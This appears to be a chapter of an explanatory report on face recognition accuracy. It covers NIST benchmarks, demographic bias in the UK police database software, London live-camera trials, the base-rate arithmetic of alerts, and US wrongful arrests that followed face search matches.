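NIST now publishes these differences for each algorithm that developers submit. For the one-to-one tables, last updated in March 2025, it sets a threshold that gives an overall FMR of 3 in 100,000. It then measures the rate separately for 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. One column gives the highest group's rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, so a value of 1 would mean no difference.

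When NIST introduced this measure in 2022, the values for false matches ranged from about 6 to over 300, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. Almost all the values for misses were between 1 and 2. The company Corsight announced that its algorithm had equal FMRs for Black and white people of both sexes. But across all the groups in NIST's test, the algorithm's highest FMR was more than 20 times the geometric mean.

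A separate table covers a test in which NIST searches good application photographs against border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 people, using eight groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives examples of how widely the results vary. In one, East Asian women had an FPIR about 200 times that of East European women. In another, the rate for West African women was 19 times that of East European women. At the other extreme, the rates were no more than three times that of East European women.

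NIST warns that these ratios depend partly on the make-up of its gallery, which contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. Adjusting for these numbers reduces the ratio of 200 to about 60 and raises the ratio of 19 to about 50. This rough correction assumes that false matches stay within groups and increase in proportion to group size. It suggests that the two ratios, though they differ about tenfold, may reflect similar differences in the software's ability to tell people apart.

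### The UK police database

British police forces make about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software they use, which is made by the German company Cognitec. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, first collected to test another police system, and a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs with equal numbers from six groups.

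With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 99.91 percent of searches for people in the gallery. The next table shows the results when the laboratory applied a threshold. Its last six columns give the share of searches for people not in the gallery that returned at least one false match.

| Threshold | Right person found | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
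|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As in the bell-curve example, a higher threshold reduced false matches for everyone but increased the ratio between groups' rates. The false match rate for Black women was about five times that for white women at 0.70 and 12 times at 0.75. At 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but the software found 87 percent of the Black people in the gallery, compared with 91 percent of the white people and 98 percent of the Asian people.

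These figures suggest two different problems. Asian people had more false matches than white people but fewer misses, as would happen if all their similarity scores were higher. A separate threshold for them could largely correct that. Black people had more of both errors, so no threshold could make the software as accurate for them as for white people.

A false match mainly harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect. The laboratory estimated the race and sex of these people, assuming that searches for people who are not in the database followed the pattern of recent arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9 percent of the top candidates but account for only 1 percent of the arrests. White men would be 29 percent of the top candidates and account for 69 percent of the arrests.

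The test included only 60 Black women, and the standard error on their 9.9 percent rate was 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 15 percent. The test photographs were better than many that the police search with, and the real gallery is about 100 times as large as the test's. Unlike in NIST's results, people over 41 had the fewest false matches. This may be partly because three-quarters of the gallery photographs showed people aged 40 or under, leaving fewer older faces to match.

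The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, said in its *Summary* (2025) of the test that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups as possible matches. It added that a trained user and an investigating officer check every possible match. The laboratory did not test these human checks, so their effect on the bias is unknown.

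Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that officials had known about the bias for over a year. Police leaders had raised the match threshold to reduce the bias, but reversed the decision after forces complained. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent. Both figures count right and wrong candidates together, so they don't measure how many useful leads the police lost. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said in December 2025 that it had learned of the bias only the week before.

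Cognitec told Biometric Update that the police were using an old version of its software and that later versions had much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says can run at settings with no significant demographic variation, and has asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the technology. An assurance of "no significant variation" is weak unless the size of the test is also reported. At a threshold of 0.85, the old software's measured false match rate was 1.2 percent for Black women and zero for white people, but the laboratory considered the differences too small to be statistically significant.

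## Government tests and live street use, 2016 to 2026

Police forces and border agencies often cite NIST test scores to justify using face recognition software. In those tests, the best software now makes almost no errors on good photographs. But in early police trials on London streets, an independent review could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. Differences in cameras, images and software explain part of the gap. The rest arises because even an accurate system produces mostly false alerts when very few of the people it scans are wanted.

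### How NIST runs its tests

NIST runs its evaluation continuously, and any developer can enter for free. The developer submits a compiled program that follows a standard interface, so NIST can run it without seeing how it works. The 2019 edition of NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* describes the entries as prototypes from the research laboratories of mostly commercial suppliers, so a high-scoring entry may differ from the product its supplier sells.

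NIST runs developers' face recognition programs on its own computers, using photographs the developers have never seen. For its 2018 report, NIST used 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people. The current tests include mugshots, visa and border-crossing photographs, and images from webcams and kiosks. Developers can submit new versions, and NIST adds the results to a public leaderboard.

NIST publishes search results without a threshold, for uses such as police investigations, and with a threshold, for automated uses such as aircraft boarding. On the main leaderboard, NIST sets each program's threshold so that 3 in 1,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery wrongly return a match, and then compares miss rates.

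### Scores by type of photograph

The best-known figures come from tests on mugshots. In February 2023, the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88 percent of faces in a gallery of 12 million, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Two years later, NEC of Japan had the best result on the 12-million gallery, with an error rate of 0.07 percent, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*.

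In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had taken first place in all the mugshot searches and in searches of border pictures with visa photographs. It said it had cut its errors in the visa-border test by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no error rates, but if NIST kept the mugshot test unchanged, first place implies an error rate on that test no higher than NEC's 0.07 percent.

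In *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother, who works on the tests at NIST, illustrated the longer trend with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. For Cogent's 2014 algorithm to accept them as the same person, its threshold would have had to be so low that 48 percent of pairs of strangers also passed. For NEC's 2014 algorithm, the figure was 0.2 percent. Two algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave the Lennon pair scores that fewer than 1 in 2 million pairs of strangers reach.

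These gains do not extend equally to every kind of picture or every developer. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* counted how many of the 105 search algorithms on NIST's leaderboard in April 2023 reached a given accuracy when the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 3 in 1,000:

| Photograph used for the search | Mugshots in the gallery | Algorithms reaching the standard |
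|---|---|---|
| Mugshot | 1.6 million | 45 above 99% |
| Mugshot taken 12 or more years apart from the one on file | 3 million | 3 above 99% |
| Webcam picture | 1.6 million | 3 above 99% |
| Side view of the face | 1.6 million | 3 above 90% |

The claim that "face recognition is 99 percent accurate" was true of fewer than half the algorithms even on recent mugshots, and of three on webcam pictures. Accuracy in one-to-one checks also depended on the type of picture. Of 503 algorithms, 233 accepted more than 99 percent of true matches between a posed photograph and a visa photograph, but none did so when one picture was unposed and the other came from a kiosk.

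These figures are more than three years old, and the leaders have improved since, but the spread between developers remains. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported on the March 2026 one-to-one results, which covered more than 350 algorithms. The newcomer Iris ID missed 1.08 percent of true matches between border pictures at a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, which placed it 112th.

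### The conditions for a perfect search

In a June 2026 talk on whether face recognition is a solved problem, Grother said that a search will succeed "100% of the time" under five conditions: the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the photograph on file is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and the image falls within what Grother calls the capture envelope. The envelope is the range of pose, lighting, blur, resolution and other qualities within which the software should work. Twins, covered faces and deliberate attacks can still defeat a search that meets all five conditions.

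Algorithms can now match a wider range of pictures. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it using other pictures of himself. Recent algorithms ranked the portrait first, with a high score, even when the search picture showed him in shadow or in full profile. But with one picture, only one algorithm found the portrait, ranking it 15th, and with another, the portrait did not reach the top 50. Photographs of one man are not enough to estimate an error rate, but they show that pictures that look usable to a person can still fail.

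Age also limits accuracy. NIST tested a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm on border pictures of people first photographed as young teenagers. In pictures taken ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5 percent of the women and 22.3 percent of the men. It was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60.

Poor images can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows a face of only 32 by 24 pixels receiving a high similarity score against a picture of someone else. Turning the head away from the camera also raises both error rates. An operator who sets a threshold using clear portraits may therefore get many more false alerts than expected when the camera is distant or badly angled.

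### People on the move

A street camera films people who are walking, looking elsewhere and partly hidden by others. NIST has tested software on this kind of footage twice. In the first round, suppliers submitted their algorithms in December 2015, and NIST's *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE)* concluded that recognising uncooperative people in video was much harder than matching portraits. In 2024, 11 developers submitted 31 algorithms, and NIST reran some of the old footage to measure progress. The results appear in Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*:

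| Scene | Gallery size | False positives allowed | Missed by the best of 2015 | Missed by the best of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | Under 0.5% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | Under 0.5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Airport-style concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Television footage | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

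Each row compares 2015 and 2024 fairly, because the footage and the limit on false positives stayed the same. The rows can't be compared with one another, because NIST allowed 200 false positives in the arena, with a gallery of 480 people, but 10 on the concourse, with a gallery 100 times as large. These limits are totals rather than rates because nobody knew how many people the 2015 footage showed. NIST did know this for its new videos, so it could calculate an FPIR for them.

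The tests covered few faces, with 50 actors each in the arena and concourse scenes and 80 in the public space. They still provide strong evidence that the software has improved at recognising moving people, as it must on a street. Television footage was the hardest because the celebrities often turned their heads and the gallery pictures were irregular. With a long lens and cooperative people, some algorithms worked at 300 metres through turbulent air, but accuracy fell considerably at 650 metres and beyond.

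### The dispute over what the scores predict

Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, argue in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* that near-perfect scores on these tests, some as high as 99.95 percent, mislead when quoted without context. They give three reasons: the test images are too good, the databases are too small, and the people in them do not represent those the technology scans.

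Their objection about images is the strongest. They point out that webcam pictures make up 14 percent of NIST's dataset and still lack the rain, movement, crowds, sunglasses and awkward angles of a street. NIST's own results for different kinds of photograph support them. So does Oosto, a company that sells video surveillance software. In 2022 it published a list of the NIST test's limitations, which Biometric Update's *Face biometrics vendors Oosto and FaceTec identify limitations to NIST FRVTs* summarises. According to Oosto, even NIST's "wild" images are fairly clear and well lit, with the camera at about face level, and the test does not measure whether software can pick a person out of a crowd. NIST's 2024 video test has since covered crowded scenes and raised cameras, which weakens the objection to NIST's work as a whole, but it is still a good objection to using a mugshot score to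 describe a street camera.

The objection about size applies to some uses and not others. NIST's largest mugshot gallery has 12 million people, whereas some services search hundreds of millions of faces from the internet, and Canmetin and colleagues expect accuracy to fall further at that scale. Live street systems have the opposite situation, because they compare passers-by with a watchlist of perhaps a few thousand people. Suppose that a threshold gives an FPIR of 3 in 1,000 in a gallery of 12 million, and that false matches rise in proportion to gallery size. Against a watchlist of 10,000, the same threshold would give

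0.003 × 10,000 / 12,000,000 = 0.0000025, or 1 in 400,000

So a mugshot test is harder than street use in this respect, although the calculation assumes equally good photographs. On poor images, the same threshold could produce many more false matches.

Canmetin and colleagues point to differences in error rates between demographic groups and, in particular, to the poor representation of children in testing. The National Physical Laboratory's live test, which London's police cite as evidence for their system, included too few people aged 12 to 18 and nobody under 12. Police who stop schoolchildren after an alert therefore have little evidence about how well the system works on children.

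The industry usually replies that its critics cite obsolete results. Tony Porter, then chief privacy officer at the software company Corsight AI and a former UK Surveillance Camera Commissioner, complained that public debate still relied on NIST's 2019 report although algorithms had advanced rapidly. In *Facial recognition & NIST*, he cited an accuracy of 99.88 percent on 12 million images and called it far beyond human capability. He also pointed to 1,500 arrests that Interpol had credited to the technology since 2016.

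Porter is right about the speed of improvement, as NIST's video results confirm. A 2019 error rate is a poor guide to the best algorithm of 2026. But better algorithms help the public only if agencies install them, and Grother lists the continued use of old ones as a risk. The UK police database was still running outdated software in 2025. Arrest totals show that the technology can be useful, but they can't be used to judge its accuracy without the number of false matches and missed suspects.

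The comparison with people is also less meaningful than it sounds. Grother estimates that a person can remember around 5,000 faces. Nobody can memorise 12 million, so any working search program exceeds human capability at that task. An officer on a street instead has to decide whether the person in front of the camera is the one in the photograph, and NIST's search tests include no human baseline for that decision.

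NIST makes modest claims for its benchmarks. In his slides, Grother states that the benchmarks are neither a certification nor a procurement decision, and he treats the system in a police investigation as the algorithm plus the human reviewer. NIST and the Oxford researchers therefore disagree less with each other than with anyone who quotes a leaderboard score as the accuracy of a deployed system.

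### Algorithms, staged scenarios and operations

Testers can examine a face recognition system at three levels. An algorithm test, such as NIST's, feeds stored images to the software. A scenario test adds cameras and volunteers in a staged setting that resembles real use. An operational test measures the installed system while its own staff run it on the people who pass by.

The US Department of Homeland Security stages scenario tests called Biometric Technology Rallies. In 2022, 575 volunteers walked through camera systems in groups of two and four, while others who had not agreed to be matched walked around the side. The testers tried all 40 combinations of four camera systems and ten matching algorithms. For groups of two, the best combination identified 97.4 percent of the volunteers, the median 93 percent and the worst 64.4 percent. Only 17 combinations exceeded the target of 95 percent.

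The cameras caused about 97 percent of the errors and the algorithms about 3 percent, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. If that split held for the median combination of camera and algorithm, a perfect algorithm would have raised its score by only about 0.2 percentage points. A test that starts with stored photographs cannot detect the camera failures, because they happen before the algorithm receives a usable picture.

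Scenario tests also leave out some conditions of street use. The volunteers knew about the test and had reason to cooperate, whereas a person avoiding arrest might look down or take another route. A police operator might be tired or busy.

Operational tests capture those conditions but make it hard to know whether the system was right. An officer can check the identity of someone the system flags, but nobody knows which wanted people walked past without causing an alert. Officers can therefore count false alerts if they check and record every alert, but they usually cannot measure the miss rate. The Bipartisan Policy Center found no independent body that ran operational tests across varied settings and published the results. Suppliers and their customers do some testing but often keep it private. Canmetin and colleagues want independent researchers to have secure access to deployment data.

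Some of the public evidence comes from regulators after something has gone wrong. The US Federal Trade Commission found that a face recognition system in Rite Aid's pharmacies had produced "thousands of false-positive matches", and in 2023 it banned the company from using facial surveillance for five years. Hom and colleagues cite the case as an example of false positives in operation.

### The London trials

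London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live face recognition between 2016 and 2019. Such a system films people as they pass and compares every face it finds with a watchlist. If a similarity score reaches a set threshold, the system alerts an officer, who compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the trials and published an independent review in 2019. They analysed 42 matches and could confirm eight, or 19 percent, as correct. Officers stopped 22 of the people matched and found that 14 were the wrong person. The other 20 matches were never checked in person, because officers rejected 16 as not credible when they looked at the pictures and lost four people in the crowd.

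Checks by officers helped, removing 16 doubtful matches before anyone was stopped. But nearly two-thirds of the people officers stopped had been wrongly matched to the watchlist. The sample is small and the software is now old, so the review is poor evidence of today's error rates. It is more useful for showing how differently the police and their critics measure error. The police divided the mistakes by all the faces scanned and reported an error rate of about 1 in 1,000, while the critics looked only at the matches and found that 19 percent were correct.

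### The 2023 test with volunteers

The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police later had the National Physical Laboratory test their technology. For its 2023 report, the laboratory added volunteers to the crowds that walked past police cameras. It knew who the volunteers were and when they passed, so it could count misses as well as false alerts and avoid the main weakness of operational data.

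The results depended largely on the threshold. At a setting of 0.60, the system detected 89 percent of the volunteers on the watchlist. About 1 in 6,000 people not on the watchlist would trigger a false alert at that setting if the list held 10,000 people, and about 1 in 60,000 if it held 1,000. At 0.64 and above, the laboratory recorded no false alerts. Below 0.60, false alerts became more common, and significantly more so for Black people than for others.

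The stricter settings can also miss more wanted people. As with Labeled Faces in the Wild, a test with no errors cannot show that false alerts would be rare enough for a street system that scans millions of faces a year.

### How many alerts are correct

The share of alerts that are correct depends on three quantities. Let N be the number of passers-by and b the base rate, meaning the share of them who are on the watchlist. Let d be the detection rate, the share of those people whom the system flags, and f the FPIR, the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. Then

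correct alerts = N × b × d

false alerts = N × (1 − b) × f

Dividing the correct alerts by all the alerts gives

share correct = b × d / [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

N cancels, so scanning a larger crowd does not change the share as long as the crowd contains the same proportion of wanted people.

Suppose that 50,000 people pass a camera, that 10 of them are on the watchlist, and that the system detects 90 percent of those. It produces nine correct alerts on average. The number of false alerts depends on the FPIR:

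| FPIR | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000 | 9 | 150 | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 5 | 64% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 0.5 | 95% |

At an FPIR of 1 in 1,000, the system wrongly flags 50 of about 50,000 people, or 0.1 percent. Those 50 false alerts are 85 percent of its 59 alerts. The police can truthfully cite 0.1 percent as the error rate, and their critics 85 percent. A passer-by who wants to know the chance of being wrongly flagged needs the first figure, while an officer deciding how much to trust an alert needs the second.

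The detection rate matters much less than the FPIR here. Raising detection from 90 to 100 percent at an FPIR of 1 in 1,000 adds one correct alert and increases the share of alerts that are correct from 15 to 17 percent. Keeping detection at 90 percent and cutting the FPIR to 1 in 10,000 increases that share to 64 percent. For rare targets, more than half of alerts are correct only when the FPIR is below roughly b × d, or about 1 in 5,600 in this example.

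The base rate, meaning the share of people in the crowd who are wanted, matters as much as the FPIR. With an FPIR of 1 in 10,000 and a detection rate of 90 percent, 90 percent of alerts would be correct if the crowd included 50 wanted people, but only 15 percent if it included one. The same system at the same settings can therefore seem reliable outside a court and useless at a quiet station. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) lists this prior probability as one way applications differ, along with their tolerance of false positives and the consequences of a mistake.

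Shortening the watchlist does not necessarily raise the share of alerts that are correct. At the National Physical Laboratory's rates for the 0.60 setting, with the same crowd of 50,000 and a watchlist of 10,000 people, 10 of them in the crowd, the system would produce 8.9 correct alerts and about 8.3 false ones. If the police cut the list to 1,000 people at random, only one of them would be in the crowd on average, and the system would produce 0.89 correct alerts and about 0.83 false ones. Far fewer innocent people would face a stop, but about 52 percent of alerts would be correct in both cases. To raise that share, the police must keep the people who are more likely than the rest of the list to pass that camera.

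### Street results in 2025 and 2026

The Metropolitan Police now report far fewer false alerts than in the early trials. Between September 2024 and September 2025, their cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, or about 1 in 300,000, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The deployments led to 962 arrests, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reported that 549 of those arrested were wanted by the courts.

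With 962 arrests and 10 false alerts, at least 99 percent of the alerts were correct if every arrest followed a correct alert. The lower false alert rate alone could explain most of the improvement since the early trials. At the old rate of 1 in 1,000, three million scans would have produced about 3,000 false alerts, and only 24 percent of alerts would have been correct, close to the 19 percent that Fussey and Murray could confirm.

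These results contradict the claim that most live alerts in London are still wrong. They do not include a miss rate, because the police cannot count the wanted people whom the cameras failed to flag. The false alert rate per face is also not directly comparable with an FPIR, because NIST counts each person in a video at most once, while a street system may scan the same person several times. If it scanned each person three times on average, the three million faces would belong to one million people, and the false alert rate per person would be 1 in 100,000.

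Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The police said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. However, chance would rarely produce such a result unless roughly half of the people scanned were Black.

A correct alert also does not necessarily justify an arrest, because watchlists can include people whom officers want to check, such as those under court-imposed conditions. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. False alerts can do harm even when they don't lead to wrongful arrests. In 2024, before the period covered by these figures, London police stopped Shaun Thompson, who works to prevent knife crime, after the system mistook him for a suspect. Canmetin and colleagues quote descriptions of the stop as intimidating and aggressive.

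A smaller operation in 2026 had almost the same error rate per face but a very different result. The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at busy London stations and received one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The error rate was about 0.0003 percent per face and 100 percent per alert.

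| Operation | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | About 0.0003% | At least 99%, if every arrest followed a correct alert |
| British Transport Police, 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | About 0.0003% | 0% |

One alert is too few to estimate the system's usual error rate. The absence of correct alerts is more informative, because at the Metropolitan Police's rate of arrests per face, 330,000 scans would have led to about 100 arrests. The watchlist may have been short or badly matched to the stations, wanted people may have avoided the cameras, or the system may have missed them. Telling these explanations apart would require volunteers on the watchlist to walk past the station cameras, as they did for the National Physical Laboratory.

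## From a computer match to a wrongful arrest, 2019 to 2026

A live street camera system flags a face only if the match score passes a threshold. A detective's search for the person in a crime-scene picture usually has no threshold, so it returns a list of candidates however weak the matches are. By June 2026, American police were known to have arrested at least 15 people after face recognition misidentified them. The software made the first mistake in these cases, but investigators, witnesses and judges then had chances to catch it.

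### How a search becomes an arrest

The police begin with a probe image, such as a still from a shop's security camera. If the picture is poor, the right person may score too low to appear near the top of the list. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit after police searched with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Sometimes the probe is the photograph on a fake identity card. A search with it can at best name the person shown on the card, who may not be the person who used it.

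The software then ranks the photographs in the gallery. If the culprit's is not among them, every face on the list belongs to someone innocent, however good the algorithm is. Let p be the probability that the gallery includes the culprit, and h the probability that the software ranks the culprit first when it does. The top candidate is the culprit with probability p × h.

Next, an analyst or detective decides whether any candidate is worth pursuing. If this person accepts the culprit with probability a and an innocent lookalike with probability c, the share of accepted top candidates who are guilty is

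p × h × a / [p × h × a + (1 − p × h) × c]

For a rough illustration, suppose the software ranks the culprit first 90 percent of the time when it can. Edakoth and colleagues found that untrained volunteers accepted 67 percent of true matches and 21 percent of the false matches that had passed a strict threshold. With those rates, the results would be:

| Chance that the culprit is in the gallery | Top candidate is the culprit | Accepted candidate is the culprit |
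|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 89% |
| 50% | 45% | 72% |
| 20% | 18% | 41% |

The analyst helps in every row, but in the last one most of the people who pass the check are still innocent. Public tests of algorithms measure h but cannot measure p, which depends on the crime and the database. A larger database, such as one of photographs from social media, is more likely to include the culprit, but it also contains closer lookalikes, who are harder for the analyst to reject.

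Police may then show a witness a photo line-up, typically of the suspect and five other people. A witness who guessed at random would pick an innocent suspect one time in six. But the software chose this suspect, perhaps from millions of people, because they look like the culprit, while the other five usually fit only a general description. A witness looking for the closest face will therefore tend to pick the suspect. The computer match and the eyewitness seem to the detective to be independent evidence, but both may rest on the same resemblance. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) made this objection in the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police held for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. It argued that a witness identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive.

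Finally, a detective asks a judge for an arrest warrant. The judge must find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime, and relies on the detective's sworn account. If the detective leaves out the face search or the poor quality of the picture, the judge cannot consider either.

Failing to disclose the use of face recognition can also damage a prosecution. In an Ohio murder case, police did not tell the judge who issued a search warrant that they had used it. They searched the home of a man named Tolbert and found a gun they said was the murder weapon. A trial judge later excluded the gun, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. Prosecutors appealed the ruling.

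### Robert Williams in Detroit

The first widely known wrongful arrest of this kind began with the theft of several watches from a Detroit shop in October 2018. In March 2019, a Michigan State Police analyst searched for the thief using a dim still from the shop's video. The results included an expired driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, the man who was later arrested. According to evidence in his lawsuit, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the software ranked the photograph ninth for similarity to the thief, but the analyst chose it as the lead. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the still beside the picture of Williams and comments that a person would find it hard to tell whether they show the same man.

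A detective showed a security contractor for the shop a photo line-up that included Williams. The contractor had watched the video but had never seen the thief in person, so she could only repeat the comparison that the software and the analyst had already made. She picked Williams. In January 2020, police arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

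Detroit settled the lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and changed its rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face search. They must also find independent evidence linking a suspect identified by a search to the crime before including that person in a photo line-up. This second rule addresses the problem that a line-up can falsely appear to corroborate the search result.

### Angela Lipps in Tennessee and North Dakota

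Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, lost far more time. A woman had used a fake identity card at several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran a face search using the card, and the software returned a photograph from Lipps's social media as a possible lead. Lucas Heck, a Fargo detective, then requested a warrant to arrest her. Lipps had never been to North Dakota, and the woman in the banks' surveillance video had a different build, face and tattoos, according to the complaint described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

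Police arrested Lipps in July 2025. She went free on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Many news stories say she spent six months in jail. Depending on the day in July she was arrested, she was held for between 146 and 176 days, so "five to six months" is more accurate.

Accounts also differ about why she was held for six months. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) attributes the detention to bail of $100,000 that she could not pay. According to the complaint, that bail applied only after her transfer to North Dakota in October. Before then, Tennessee had held her while it resolved alleged probation violations from earlier, unrelated conduct. The face search led to her arrest but may not explain the full length of her detention.

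Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, acknowledged in March 2026 that investigators had made errors and said they should not have used the face recognition tool. Lipps, who says she lost her home and car while in jail, sued the city and Heck for $10 million in September. The city denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case. One of her lawyers told Ratanpal that the authorities had never said that Lipps was not involved (*Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, 2026).

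Responsibility was divided between two police departments. Lipps does not accuse Heck, the detective who sought the warrant, of running the search, so Heck was relying on another department's use of the software. A rule that covers only the software's operator would not have applied to him.

### Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky

On August 30, 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a face recognition search on a still from the bank's camera. The results included an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man, so at least one result was wrong. Osorio's lawsuit does not explain why Kilmer chose him, according to a newsletter's account of the case, *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026). Kilmer's warrant application mentioned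 "investigatory tools" but not face recognition.

According to the newsletter, police arrested Osorio in Florida on January 9, 2025, and he left jail on bond on January 24. The trade publication ID Tech dates the arrest to 2024, the year of the attempted fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2025 after Osorio proved that he had been at work in Nebraska.

In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against Kilmer. Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law. Meredith found good reason to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had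 fully explained how he identified Osorio.

The ruling does not establish what Kilmer did, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. A decision by one district judge also does not bind other courts. But the principle does not depend on the software's error rate, so it is more durable than a ruling about one product. Even an excellent algorithm returns an innocent person when the culprit is not in its database, so a police force cannot make up for missing corroboration by buying a better algorithm.

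### Jacksonville, and how many cases there are

Robert Dillon's case in Florida involved three agencies. Jacksonville Beach police were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. According to Dillon's lawyers, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the face recognition search on a system operated by the sheriff of Pinellas County. *AI facial recognition technology under scrutiny in Florida lawsuit* reports that the system returned Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, as a "93% match". That figure was a score for how similar the faces looked, not the probability that Dillon was the man police wanted.

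Dillon alleges in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the officer who sought the warrant left out much of what would have cleared him, including the low quality of the probe image and a licence plate search that had not placed his vehicles in the area. Someone had also described the suspect as a "regular" at the restaurant, which was hardly possible for a man living in Fort Myers. Body-camera video shows a deputy at his home in August 2024, though CBS News dates the arrest to 2023. Prosecutors dropped the charges that October. Jacksonville Beach police responded that the state attorney's office decides whether to proceed with a warrant request, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026).

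In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) attributes more than one wrongful arrest in Jacksonville, not just Dillon's, to officers who treated candidate matches as probable cause.

Counts of known wrongful arrests vary. The Federation of American Scientists gave at least nine for the United States in March 2026. The ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*, which announced Dillon's lawsuit that June, put the number at 15. Dillon's attorneys put it at more than two dozen since 2019, according to News4Jax's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (2026). The best supported figure is at least 15, because the ACLU, which represents victims and tracks such arrests, published it directly. Cases that came to light after June may have raised the count.

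None of these numbers gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many face searches American police run, how many lead to arrests, or how many wrong arrests remain undetected. Lipps had bank records, and Osorio had an employer who could place him in another state. An innocent person who lives near the crime and was home alone may have no such proof. If that person pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence, the case is recorded as a success.

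### Experiments on the human check

In the candidate-list test by White and colleagues, passport officers did no better than students, who gave the wrong answer on more than half the lists for adults and more than 60 percent of the lists for children. Yet police departments usually describe the analyst as the safeguard against the software's mistakes.

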